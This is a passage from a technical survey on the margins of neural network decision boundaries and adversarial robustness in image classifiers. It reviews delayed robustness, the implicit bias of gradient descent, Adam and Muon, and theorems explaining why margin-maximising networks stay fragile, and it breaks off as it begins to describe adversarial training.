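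The effect appeared in multilayer perceptrons on MNIST and in convolutional networks on several datasets of colour photographs. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 began to resist attacks after about 10,000 training steps (weight updates). After 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its ordinary accuracy.

An attack that gets weaker during training could produce the same curves, because robust accuracy can then rise even if the boundary does not move. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which approaches zero as a network becomes more confident. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, saw this in networks they trained for many epochs beyond the lowest test loss. At inputs far from the boundary, many gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the fast gradient sign method became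 much less effective.

Humayun and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and robust accuracy still increased. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) replicated the result more broadly in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Their version of AutoAttack for images includes an attack on logit differences, an attack that needs no gradients, and FAB. They found delayed robustness in a multilayer perceptron with residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), in ResNet-18 and in two vision transformers.

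However, this replication covers only very small changes to the images. The l-infinity limit was 0.03 for MNIST and 0.0025 for the CIFAR-10 networks, less than a tenth of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The results confirm that robustness can increase late in ordinary training, but not the high robust accuracies that Humayun and colleagues measured with PGD for much larger changes.

Humayun and colleagues found that delayed robustness began earlier in wider and deeper networks, with larger batches and with more training data. Training with random labels postponed the underlying changes in the network's linear regions. Batch normalisation, which centres and rescales each unit's input over the current batch, greatly delayed the robustness or prevented it.

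### Where the linear regions go

Humayun and colleagues attribute delayed robustness to movement of the network's linear regions, within which every logit is a linear function of the pixels. To estimate how many regions meet near an image, they choose random perpendicular directions, usually 25, and take a small step both ways along each. They then count the ReLUs, across all layers, that are on at some of these points and off at others.

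The count usually fell early in training, rose until the network had fitted its training images, and then fell again. The second fall began before robust accuracy started to rise. Slices computed with SplineCam showed that the borders between regions had gathered near the decision boundary. In one perceptron, two slices near the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two slices of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Batch normalisation counteracts this movement because it keeps the surfaces on which ReLUs switch close to the training data.

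However, the borders between linear regions can move away from an image while its input margin stays the same, because they are not the decision boundary. For example, if the gap between the top two logits is 3 and has a slope of 30 throughout a large region, the boundary is 0.1 away. The margin grows only if the gap also closes more slowly on the way to the boundary. The steepest slopes in the slices were near the boundary, which is consistent with such a change, but Humayun and colleagues did not measure the distances from images to the boundary.

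Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the movement to "massive activations", a few activations that grow far larger than the rest. These can push the inputs of many ReLUs so far from zero that a small change to the image no longer switches them on or off. In one multilayer perceptron, setting the largest activation before the last layer to zero raised the number of regions in a slice from 3,083 to 4,558.

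In a vision transformer, removing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40% to 22%. Removing four random activations made almost no difference. But removing the largest ones also lowered ordinary accuracy from 72% to 59%, so general damage to the network may partly explain the loss of robustness.

No one has yet explained why the regions move so late. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes developing a theory of how the regions change during training as a significant unsolved problem, even for shallow networks.

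Another study appears to show that the decision boundary becomes simpler late in training. Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, plotted the boundary between cats and dogs among the last-layer activations of VGG19, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The boundary took on complicated shapes when training accuracy was above 99%, then became almost straight.

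We can infer little about input margins from this result. Only a linear layer follows these activations, so the boundary between two classes is flat in activation space at every stage of training. The complicated shapes came from reducing 512 activations to two dimensions and filling in the plot from nearby training images. They probably disappeared because the cats' and dogs' activations stopped overlapping, which can happen without the boundary moving away from any image in pixel space.

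### Do the early and late findings conflict?

Mickisch and colleagues report average distances, while Humayun and colleagues report the share of test images that survive an attack of a given size. These measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose two correctly classified images have l-infinity margins of 0.01 and 0.25. The average is 0.13, and an attack of size 0.03 succeeds only on the first image. If the margins change to 0.05 and 0.09, the average falls to 0.07, but the attack now fails on both.

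The studies may also describe different phases of training. The MNIST perceptron of Humayun and colleagues became robust after 10,000 steps, which is 2,000 epochs because it trained on only 1,000 images in batches of 200. Mickisch and colleagues show 40 epochs. The difference is much smaller in steps, since 40 epochs on the 60,000 training images of Fashion-MNIST would be about 19,000 steps with a typical batch size of 128. Delayed robustness also appeared earlier with larger datasets, so the length of training may not fully explain the disagreement.

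Better evidence for a late reversal comes from *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020), which measured distances. They trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, in most cases for 350 epochs, and continued long after the networks had fitted almost every training image. From that point to the end of training, the smallest change needed to alter the predicted class grew by a median of 2.5% of the image's length and a mean of 24.5%, so a few combinations of network and dataset must have had much larger gains than the rest.

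This is the same kind of margin that Mickisch and colleagues saw shrinking. Their MNIST perceptron had almost no errors and its margins were still falling, so fitting the training data cannot be enough to reverse the decline. They also state that their findings held with longer training, although they published no curves for it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that later training made their networks more vulnerable.

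Differences in how the networks were trained could matter. Papyan and colleagues divided the step size by ten twice during training and penalised large weights throughout. Some of their networks used batch normalisation, so batch normalisation does not always prevent margins from growing late in training, even if it suppresses delayed robustness. None of these studies varied such choices one at a time while tracking distances, so the cause of the reversal remains unknown. Theorems showing that a margin grows late in training do not settle the question, because they concern the normalised margin, not the distance to the boundary.

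## Which margin does gradient descent maximise, and how fast?

For a linear classifier, gradient descent slowly approaches the boundary with the widest l2 input margin, although the loss has no distance term. For deep networks without biases, it instead raises the normalised margin, and the boundary can move closer to the images while that margin grows. Other training algorithms maximise different margins.

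### Linear classifiers

Suppose that a flat boundary through the origin can separate two classes of training points. Scaling up the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the weights grow without limit during training, but only their direction affects the boundary. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches that of the support vector machine from any starting point, if the step size is small enough. After t steps the weights are

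w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training point an output margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the loss. For large output margins u, the cross-entropy loss is close to exp(−u), so each training point contributes about exp(−u) to the gradient. If two points have output margins of 5 and 10, the first contributes e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much as the second. Doubling the weights raises the margins to 10 and 20 and the ratio to about 22,000. Eventually, nearly all of the growth in the weights comes from the points with the smallest margin, which are the support vectors. Their margin grows at a rate proportional to exp(−u), which gives u = ln t plus a constant. Soudry and colleagues report later work in which losses that fall off more slowly, such as those that fall as a power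 of u, did not lead to the widest margin.

Two training points are enough to show how slow this is. Put (1, 2) in the positive class and (−1, −2) in the negative class. Every gradient step then adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at (0.4, −0.2), which is perpendicular to (1, 2), this starting vector never disappears. With the loss exp(−u) and a step size of 0.1, the weights after t steps are about

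(0.2, 0.4) ln t + (0.4, −0.2).

The boundary is tilted by 8.2° from the best one after 1,000 steps and by 4.1° after a million, because halving the tilt requires squaring the number of steps. Between those two points, the training loss, which falls like 1/t, drops by a factor of 1,000.

The growing weights also explain why the test loss can rise while the test error improves, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed. Larger weights make the output margins of misclassified images more negative, which increases the loss on those images. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and saw the validation loss rise from 0.52 at epoch 50 to 1.18 at epoch 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using the error rather than the loss to decide when to stop training.

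Adding a bias changes the result slightly. Gradient descent treats the bias as one more weight, attached to a constant input of 1, so it minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². The resulting boundary generally differs from the support vector machine's.

### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li proved that once the cross-entropy loss summed over the training images is below ln 2, further training raises a homogeneous network's normalised margin, apart from brief dips. The normalised margin is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, the L-th power of the norm of the weights. A summed loss below ln 2 means that the network classifies every training image correctly, because a single misclassified image adds at least ln 2 to the loss. For ReLU networks the proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

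To deal with the dips, Lyu and Li used a smoothed version of the margin. Let qₙ be the output margin of training image n, and let E be the sum of exp(−qₙ) over all N images. The smoothed margin is

ln(1/E) / ‖θ‖ᴸ.

The smoothed margin is below the normalised margin by at most ln N / ‖θ‖ᴸ, a gap that shrinks to zero as the weights grow. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that the smoothed margin never falls once E is below 1. Let G be the length of the gradient of E with respect to the weights.

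- Under gradient flow the weights move at speed G and E falls at the rate G². The logarithm of the numerator, ln ln(1/E), therefore rises at the rate G² / (E ln(1/E)).
- The norm of the weights cannot grow faster than the weights move, so the logarithm of the denominator, L ln‖θ‖, rises at a rate of at most LG/‖θ‖.
- Homogeneity implies that ‖θ‖G is at least L Σ qₙ exp(−qₙ). Every qₙ is at least ln(1/E), so ‖θ‖G is at least L E ln(1/E).

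The first and last points together imply that the numerator's logarithm rises at a rate of at least LG/‖θ‖, which is the fastest the denominator's logarithm can rise.

A margin that never falls may still level off far below its maximum. Maximising the normalised margin is equivalent to finding the shortest θ that gives every training image an output margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li proved that any direction in which the weights settle is that of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point, or KKT point, of this problem. At such a point every output margin is at least 1, and

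θ = Σ λₙ ∇qₙ,

where ∇qₙ is the gradient of qₙ with respect to the weights. The numbers λₙ are never negative, and they are zero for every image whose output margin is above 1. The images with λₙ > 0 play the role of support vectors.

For a linear classifier, a KKT point always gives the widest margin. For a deep network it need not be even a local optimum, as Tsilivis and colleagues note. Take a network with two weights in a row for each of two pixels, so that its score is

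u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂,

and train it on the points (1, 2) and (−1, −2) from before. The output margin of both points is u₁v₁ + 2u₂v₂, and L = 2. If u₂ and v₂ start at zero they stay there, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Training then leads to a network with u₁ = v₁ that ignores the second pixel. This is a KKT point with a normalised margin of 1/2, but a network that used only the second pixel would have a normalised margin of 1. The starting point is contrived, since u₂ and v₂ would outgrow u₁ and v₁ if they began even slightly above zero. Deep networks can have many such points, and the theorem does not exclude any of them.

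Lyu and Li's proof also left open whether the weights settle in one direction. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that they do under gradient flow, in networks built from fully connected, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. Each training image's output margin, divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, therefore converges too. The proof needs a mild technical condition to rule out functions on which gradient flow spirals forever. It also excludes biases and skip connections, but Ji and Telgarsky saw the same convergence on CIFAR-10 in DenseNet, which has both. The boundary can still move a long way before it settles. In a network with 10,000 hidden units trained on simple artificial data, it kept changing well after the network had classified every training point correctly.

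### Why input margins can shrink at the same time

The normalised margin gives only a lower bound on the distance from a training image to the boundary. Lyu and Li point out that an image's input margin is at least

(its output margin / ‖θ‖ᴸ) / β,

where β is the Lipschitz constant of the output margin after all the weights have been divided by their norm. The value of β can change during training, and if it rises faster than the normalised margin, this lower bound falls.

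For example, in the network with two weights per pixel, let u₁ and v₁ start at 1, and let u₂ and v₂ start at a small positive value. As u₂ and v₂ overtake u₁ and v₁, the boundary turns from the line x₁ = 0 towards the line x₂ = 0. The normalised margin rises throughout, from about 0.5 to 1. The l2 input margin of both points grows from about 1 to √5 ≈ 2.24, the widest possible, and then shrinks to 2. While it shrinks, the normalised margin rises by 20%, but β rises by 34%.

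The theorems therefore do not contradict the shrinking input margins that Mickisch and colleagues measured. The theorems also apply only after the network has fitted every training image, and the normalised margin depends on the image with the smallest margin, whereas Mickisch and colleagues averaged over many images. Their 40 epochs may also have been too few to show an effect that grows with the logarithm of time.

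Lyu and Li tested whether a much higher normalised margin makes a network more robust. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, without biases after the first layer, and increased the step size as the loss fell. They normalised the output margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of ‖θ‖ᴸ. Between epochs 38 and 935, the normalised margin grew eightfold, and robust accuracy against l2 perturbations larger than 0.3 improved on both training and test images. By epoch 10,000 the normalised margin had grown by another factor of 2.6, but robust accuracy had barely improved at some perturbation sizes. Against perturbations smaller than 0.2, robust accuracy on test images was nearly the same at every checkpoint.

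This experiment supports the idea that very long training can move the boundary away from images, as Papyan and colleagues also found. But the experiment needed an unusual schedule that reduced the loss to about 10⁻⁸⁸². With a constant step size of 0.01, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was about 0.00018, less than half the margin reached by epoch 935 with the schedule.

### Two neurons and two training points

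Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, calculated how fast the input margin itself approaches its maximum in a very small ReLU network. Its input is a single number x, and its score is

ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

The training points are −1 in the negative class and +1 in the positive class, so the boundary with the largest input margin is at 0, where the margin is 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that gradient flow approaches this boundary once it has classified both points correctly. On other data, the same bias in gradient flow can lead to networks that misclassify inputs after small changes.

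After enough training, each neuron is active on only one of the two points. The first then has an output margin of m₁ = w₁ + b₁ at +1, and the second gives m₂ = b₂ − w₂ at −1. With the loss ½exp(−m₁) + ½exp(−m₂) and a step size η, each step raises w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, ½η exp(−m₁). It raises b₂ and lowers w₂ by ½η exp(−m₂). The boundary is where the two neurons cancel:

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

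Because w₁ and b₁ rise at the same rate, w₁ − b₁ stays constant, as does w₂ + b₂. The smaller of the two output margins always grows faster, so they gradually become equal. As a result, b₂ − b₁ approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while w₁ − w₂ grows like ln t. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore shrinks like a constant divided by ln t.

The table shows one run with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and both biases at zero, calculated for very small steps. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Here L = 1 because training changes only one layer. The largest possible normalised margin is 1.

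| Time | Boundary x* | Input margin | Normalised margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.824 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 0.192 | 0.808 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.860 | 0.96 |
| 10⁶ | 0.078 | 0.922 | 0.990 |
| 10¹² | 0.041 | 0.959 | 0.997 |

With zero biases, the boundary starts where the input margin is largest. The point −1 has the smaller output margin, so early training mostly changes the second neuron and pushes the boundary towards +1. The input margin falls by 19% while the normalised margin rises almost sixfold. Once the two output margins are nearly equal, the boundary moves back towards its starting position, and halving its remaining displacement requires roughly squaring the training time.

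Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t from almost every starting point with a loss below 0.5. They ran 10,000 simulations with a standard random initialisation, of which 2,368 learned to classify both points. In about 10% of these, the constant in the numerator was at least 1. Bringing the boundary within 0.01 of the best position then requires w₁ − w₂ to reach about 100, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴³, steps.

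They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, because part of a larger network could have the same slow dynamics. This is plausible but not proved. The margin can also be large even if it approaches the maximum slowly. In the run above, the input margin never falls below 80% of the widest possible. The result is a more serious problem for explanations of robustness that depend on training reaching the theoretical limit.

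### The optimiser changes the margin

Gradient descent favours the l2 norm of the weights because it is steepest descent in that norm. *Steepest descent* methods take the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size in a chosen norm. The l-infinity norm gives sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. The l1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient.

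Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, after fitting the training data, each method raises a smoothed version of the smallest output margin divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where ‖·‖ is the method's own norm, and that its weights approach KKT points of the corresponding problem. The proof is the same as the one above for the l2 norm, except that the gradient is measured in the dual norm. These are parameter margins, because the norm applies to the weights. The normalised margin is the l2 parameter margin. Sign descent raises the l-infinity parameter margin, which is different from the l-infinity distance between an image and the boundary. Tsilivis and colleagues name the margins after the dual norms, so their "l1 margin" is the l-infinity parameter margin.

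For a linear classifier trained on (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the three methods lead to three different boundaries:

| Method | Direction of the weights | l2 input margin | l-infinity input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Coordinate descent keeps the l1 norm of the weights small, which gives the widest l-infinity input margin because l1 is the dual of l-infinity. This correspondence is not exact in a deep network, because the norm covers the weights of all layers.

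In experiments with small ReLU networks, Tsilivis and colleagues found that each method increased its own parameter margin after fitting the data. Switching some networks from gradient descent to coordinate descent at that point improved test accuracy only slightly, much less than using coordinate descent from the start did. Early training therefore mattered more in this task than the margin reached later.

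Most practitioners use Adam rather than sign descent or coordinate descent. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and each step is proportional to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. Adam also adds a tiny constant, typically 10⁻⁸, to the denominator. When the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues saw both phases on MNIST, but the second began only at losses below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing. Theorists therefore often leave the constant out.

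In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that Adam favours the l-infinity parameter margin if the learning rate shrinks faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−2/3) for a three-layer network. The proof assumes that the direction of the weights converges and that the network is smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU.

They also analysed Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradients over recent steps, then adjusts the resulting matrix so that it stretches all of its active directions equally. Muon favours the margin measured with the largest spectral norm of any layer, where the spectral norm is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a Lipschitz constant for a fully connected ReLU network without biases, so in such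 a network this parameter margin is a lower bound on the l2 input margin, though often a loose one. On MNIST, networks trained with Muon did reach the largest spectral margins, and those trained with Adam or a version of sign descent reached the largest l-infinity parameter margins, including when the networks used ReLU.

Many people train with a constant or slowly decaying learning rate, and there the result for Adam changes. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) considered learning rates proportional to t^α and found three regimes:

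- If α is below 1/L − 1, Adam favours the l-infinity parameter margin, as before.
- If α is between 1/L − 1 and 1/L − 1/2, they could prove the same preference only by assuming that the direction of the gradient converges and that none of its entries vanish in the limit.
- If α is above 1/L − 1/2, Adam has no fixed margin preference on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. A constant learning rate falls in this regime for any network with more than two layers.

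In the last case the loss falls so quickly that the large gradients from early training still dominate the running average of squared gradients. The relative sizes of these averages then freeze, and Adam becomes gradient descent with a separate, fixed step size for each weight. It favours a weighted l2 parameter margin whose weighting depends on the early gradients and therefore on the starting weights. Gronich and Vardi proved that, for deep linear networks, no single norm can describe the outcome for all starting points and datasets. The weighted margin applies to homogeneous networks in general, including those with ReLU.

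Gronich and Vardi tested these predictions on three-layer ReLU networks that learned to separate even from odd MNIST digits. The l-infinity parameter margin was largest when the learning rate decayed as t^(−0.7), smaller for t^(−0.5) and t^(−0.3), and smallest for t^(−0.1) and a fixed rate. The order stayed the same when they restored the constant of 10⁻⁸, although late in training the constant began to shift the strongly decaying runs towards the l2 parameter margin.

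## Why can a maximum-margin network still be easy to fool?

A network can have a large normalised margin even if its decision boundary passes very close to the training images. The normalised margin is large when small weights produce large output margins, and a network can keep its weights small by combining many patterns in one neuron. An attacker can then fool the network by changing all of those patterns slightly at once. Theorists have proved that gradient descent leads to such networks on several kinds of artificial data, although much more robust networks exist for the same data.

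### Three networks for the same images

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the conflict with inputs that each have a single non-zero entry. Suppose there are 784 training images of 784 pixels each, and image i has the value 28 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. Images whose bright pixel is among the first 392 are in the positive class, and the rest are in the negative class. Any two images are 28√2 ≈ 39.6 apart, so the largest l2 input margin a classifier could give every image is 19.8.

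Each of these two-layer ReLU networks has an output margin of 1 on every image:

- The thresholded network has a neuron ReLU(xⱼ/14 − 1) for each pixel, which switches on only if the pixel exceeds 14. The score is the sum of the first 392 neurons minus the sum of the others.
- The network without thresholds is the same, but its neurons are ReLU(xⱼ/28).
- The summed network has only two neurons. One adds up the first 392 pixels and divides by 28, and the other does the same for the remaining pixels. The score is the first neuron's output minus the second's.

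| Network | Normalised margin | l2 input margin |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 0.0006 | 14 |
| Without thresholds | 0.018 | 1.41 |
| Summed | 0.35 | 1 |

For these two-layer networks, the normalised margin is the output margin divided by ‖θ‖². The table uses the smallest ‖θ‖ that produces each network's scores, which requires each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to have equal norms.

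The summed network shows why the order reverses. For the image whose first pixel is 28, the positive neuron outputs 1 and the negative neuron outputs 0. An attacker lowers each of the first 392 pixels by 1/28 ≈ 0.036 and raises each of the others by the same amount. The whole change has an l2 length of only 1, but each neuron adds up 392 of these small changes, so the positive neuron's output falls to 0.5, the negative neuron's rises to 0.5, and the image is on the boundary.

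In the thresholded network, the same attack affects only the neuron for the bright pixel, because the others stay off until their pixels exceed 14. But each threshold needs a bias of −1, 14 times the size of the neuron's weight of 1/14. These biases account for most of ‖θ‖ and make the normalised margin tiny.

### Nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two-layer ReLU networks of any width. Their training set has m nearly orthogonal points of length √d in d dimensions. The theorem requires m to be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. After gradient flow has fitted such data, the network's weights approach the direction of a KKT point of the normalised-margin problem. The theorem covers every KKT point, so it applies whichever one training approaches.

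At each of these points, a single vector z can flip every training point. Subtracting z from a positive training point makes the network classify it as negative, and adding z to a negative one does the reverse. The direction of z is Σ yᵢxᵢ, where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. If each class has a fixed share of the training points, the l2 length of z is at most a constant times √(d/m). By contrast, if the training points are exactly orthogonal, a thresholded network with one neuron per training point can withstand any change of length up to √d/4.

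The proof follows the score of a positive point as z is subtracted:

- The point starts with a score of exactly 1, because under these assumptions every training point is a support vector.
- The inputs to the positive neurons do not rise. Their weights are combinations of training points, and z has a component along all of them.
- The inputs to the negative neurons rise. Some of these neurons may be off at first, but the first part of the change is enough to bring them to their switching points. The rest raises their total output by at least 2, so the score ends at −1 or below.

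The vector z depends only on the training data, so the same change fools every network that gradient flow could approach. Similarly, one change can often fool a real network on many images, and adversarial examples for one real network often fool another.

The theorem covers only small training sets. For random points on a sphere, m can grow only about as fast as √d, and z then has a length of roughly d^(1/4). Vardi and colleagues tested larger sets in simulations with 100 to 1,000 dimensions and up to d^1.5 points. A change along a single direction, much shorter than √d, still flipped the classification of every point whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the points had margins in this range. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

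### Accurate on new data but still fragile

The result for nearly orthogonal points concerns only the training data, so it leaves open whether overfitting makes the network easy to fool. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) ruled out that explanation for data that form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and all points in a cluster have the same label. Random noise around each centre has a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, so a typical point may be as far from its centre as the centre is from zero.

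They proved two things about every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network trained on at least k(ln d)² points:

- The network classifies almost all new points correctly, however many neurons it has.
- One vector with an l2 length of at most a constant times √(d/k) flips almost all new points, if each class has a fixed share of the clusters.

The boundary can be far from the points in this data. Another two-layer network classifies almost all points correctly and withstands input changes of up to √d/8. It has one neuron per cluster, with a threshold that keeps the neuron off for the other clusters. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is accurate and withstands changes proportional to √d.

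The trained network is fragile because its score responds to all k cluster directions, even near a point that belongs to only one cluster. Moving a little along every cluster direction adds k small changes to the score, while the length of the move grows only as √k. With four times as many clusters, the adversarial perturbation that is guaranteed to exist is half as long.

These theorems describe the limit of training, which gradient descent approaches very slowly. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem can appear after a finite number of steps. The paper studied the case where the cluster centres are exactly orthogonal, the starting weights are very small and the second layer is fixed. Each neuron's weights came to point almost exactly towards the average of the cluster centres in its class, as in the summed network above.

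Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated how much this averaging reduces robustness when the cluster centres are orthogonal with length 1 and there is little noise. If the two classes together have K clusters, the averaged network withstands l2 changes of up to about 1/√K. The best possible classifier withstands changes of up to about √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two centres. With one cluster per class, K = 2 and the two limits are equal, so averaging does not reduce robustness. The averaged network's limit falls to about 0.22 with 20 clusters and about 0.07 with 200.

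### Directions that training never changes

A boundary can also be close to the data because training leaves some components of the weights at their random starting values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data confined to a linear subspace with ℓ fewer dimensions than the d-dimensional input space. The gradient for a neuron's weight vector is a combination of training inputs, which all lie in the subspace, so training never changes the component of the vector perpendicular to it.

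They proved that, with standard starting weights, the slope of the score perpendicular to the subspace is very likely to be at least

√(kℓ / 2md),

where k of the network's m neurons are active at the input. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are unused, the slope is at least 0.35 for any number of pixels. The length of a typical image grows with √d, so the change that closes a given score gap can be small relative to the image.

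A steep slope alone does not guarantee a nearby boundary, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving any input in the subspace along a single perpendicular direction can change its predicted class. The l2 length of the move required is at most a constant times the input's score if a fixed share of the dimensions is unused and a fixed share of the neurons is active and pushes the score towards the other class. The proof requires many more unused dimensions than neurons.

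At a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem, the first-layer weights are combinations of training inputs, so they have no part perpendicular to the span of those inputs. Maximising the normalised margin therefore does not cause this weakness. But the part of the weights within the span grows so slowly that the random perpendicular part left over from initialisation can still matter when training stops.

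Smaller starting weights and weight decay both reduce the problem. If weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.01% at each step, 37% of the perpendicular part remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000.

### Changing the activation or the labels

Min and Vidal proposed an activation that makes averaging less attractive. Their polynomial ReLU gives a neuron with weights w the output

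ReLU(w · x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹,

which is ordinary ReLU for p = 1. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. A neuron that points straight at a cluster loses nothing, while one that points between clusters loses a lot.

Suppose a class has four orthogonal cluster centres of length 1, and define a neuron's size as ‖w‖ times its output weight. A neuron that points at the average of the centres has a cosine of 1/2 with each. With ordinary ReLU, it needs a size of 2 to contribute 1 to the score at every centre, while four separate neurons need a total size of 4. With p = 3, the averaged neuron needs a size of 8 and the separate neurons still need 4. The two designs need the same total size at p = 2, whatever the number of clusters, and separate neurons need less when p is above 2.

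In 2024 Min and Vidal proved that a polynomial ReLU network with a separate neuron for each cluster is robust, but they only conjectured that gradient flow would find such a network. When they trained networks on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons learned the two class averages with exponent p = 1 and all ten cluster centres with p = 3.

*Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved the conjecture for p > 2 under certain conditions. In a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), the data come from normally distributed clusters, and "orthonormal" means that the cluster centres are orthogonal and have length 1. No classifier can reliably withstand l2 changes of √2/2 on such data. If the clusters are tight enough, gradient flow finds a network that comes close to this limit without training on adversarial examples.

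The proof uses a squared loss instead of cross-entropy and requires very small starting weights. Each cluster must also start with at least one neuron of its class that points clearly closer to it than to the class's other clusters. Random starting weights do not meet this last condition in high dimensions, but they still produced robust networks in simulations. In another simulation, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a deeper ReLU network and a network with tanh activations were much less robust than the polynomial network.

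More detailed labels can also prevent averaging. Li and colleagues proved that if a two-layer ReLU network learns to identify each cluster instead of only the two classes, gradient descent gives each neuron a single cluster direction. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes then gives a classifier that withstands input changes of a size proportional to √d. The labels alone do not guarantee this, because other networks can fit them perfectly and still be fragile.

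### How closely do real images match the theory?

Real images only partly resemble these datasets. Min and Vidal found that after subtracting the average MNIST image, two images of the same digit usually have a large positive correlation, while images of different digits have a small or negative one, so the data form roughly ten clusters. Melamed and colleagues found that 153 of 784 dimensions contain 95% of the variance in MNIST, and 216 of 3,072 do so for CIFAR-10. The other dimensions still contain some variance, so training can change the weights in those directions. Frei and colleagues' assumptions imply that a flat boundary can separate the classes, which is unrealistic for photographs of varied objects. All of these theorems concern two-layer fully connected networks, not convolutional ones.

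The experiments on images mostly agree with the predicted remedies:

- Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits. Robust accuracy against l-infinity changes rose with p, and accuracy on unchanged images rose slightly too. A similar gain appeared on photographs of objects when the networks classified features from a pre-trained convolutional network.
- Li and colleagues trained the convolutional network ResNet-18 on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks that had learned all ten original labels were more robust to l2 attacks on the two-class task than networks that had learned only two.
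- Melamed and colleagues reduced MNIST to 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks on it. Smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the boundary away perpendicular to the data, but had almost no effect along the data.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the MNIST experiment, the polynomial ReLU neurons did not learn individual digits, so the networks must have become more robust in some other way. Li and colleagues observed averaging on CIFAR-10, but only in new layers trained on the features of a network that already separated the ten classes. The attacks on ResNet-18 used PGD, which can overstate robustness.

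Averaging over a few clusters would also reduce the input margin only modestly. By Min and Vidal's figures, the margin shrinks by a factor of √(K/2) for K clusters, which is 2.2 for ten. A tenfold reduction would take 200 clusters. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks learn from ten separate labels, yet tiny changes to an image still fool them. Each class could contain many smaller clusters that the network averages, but the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in the images could also explain this weakness.

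## Can training push the boundary away from images?

Training can push the decision boundary away from most images, but this usually lowers accuracy on unchanged images. When an attacker can change every pixel by up to 8/255, the best networks classify about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while ordinary networks classify almost none correctly. Adversarial training enlarges input margins indirectly, while other methods estimate each image's margin and include it in the loss. Even with a good estimate, these other methods work only if the resulting weight updates move the boundary.

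### Adversarial training

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it. The network's weights θ should minimise the average over the training images of

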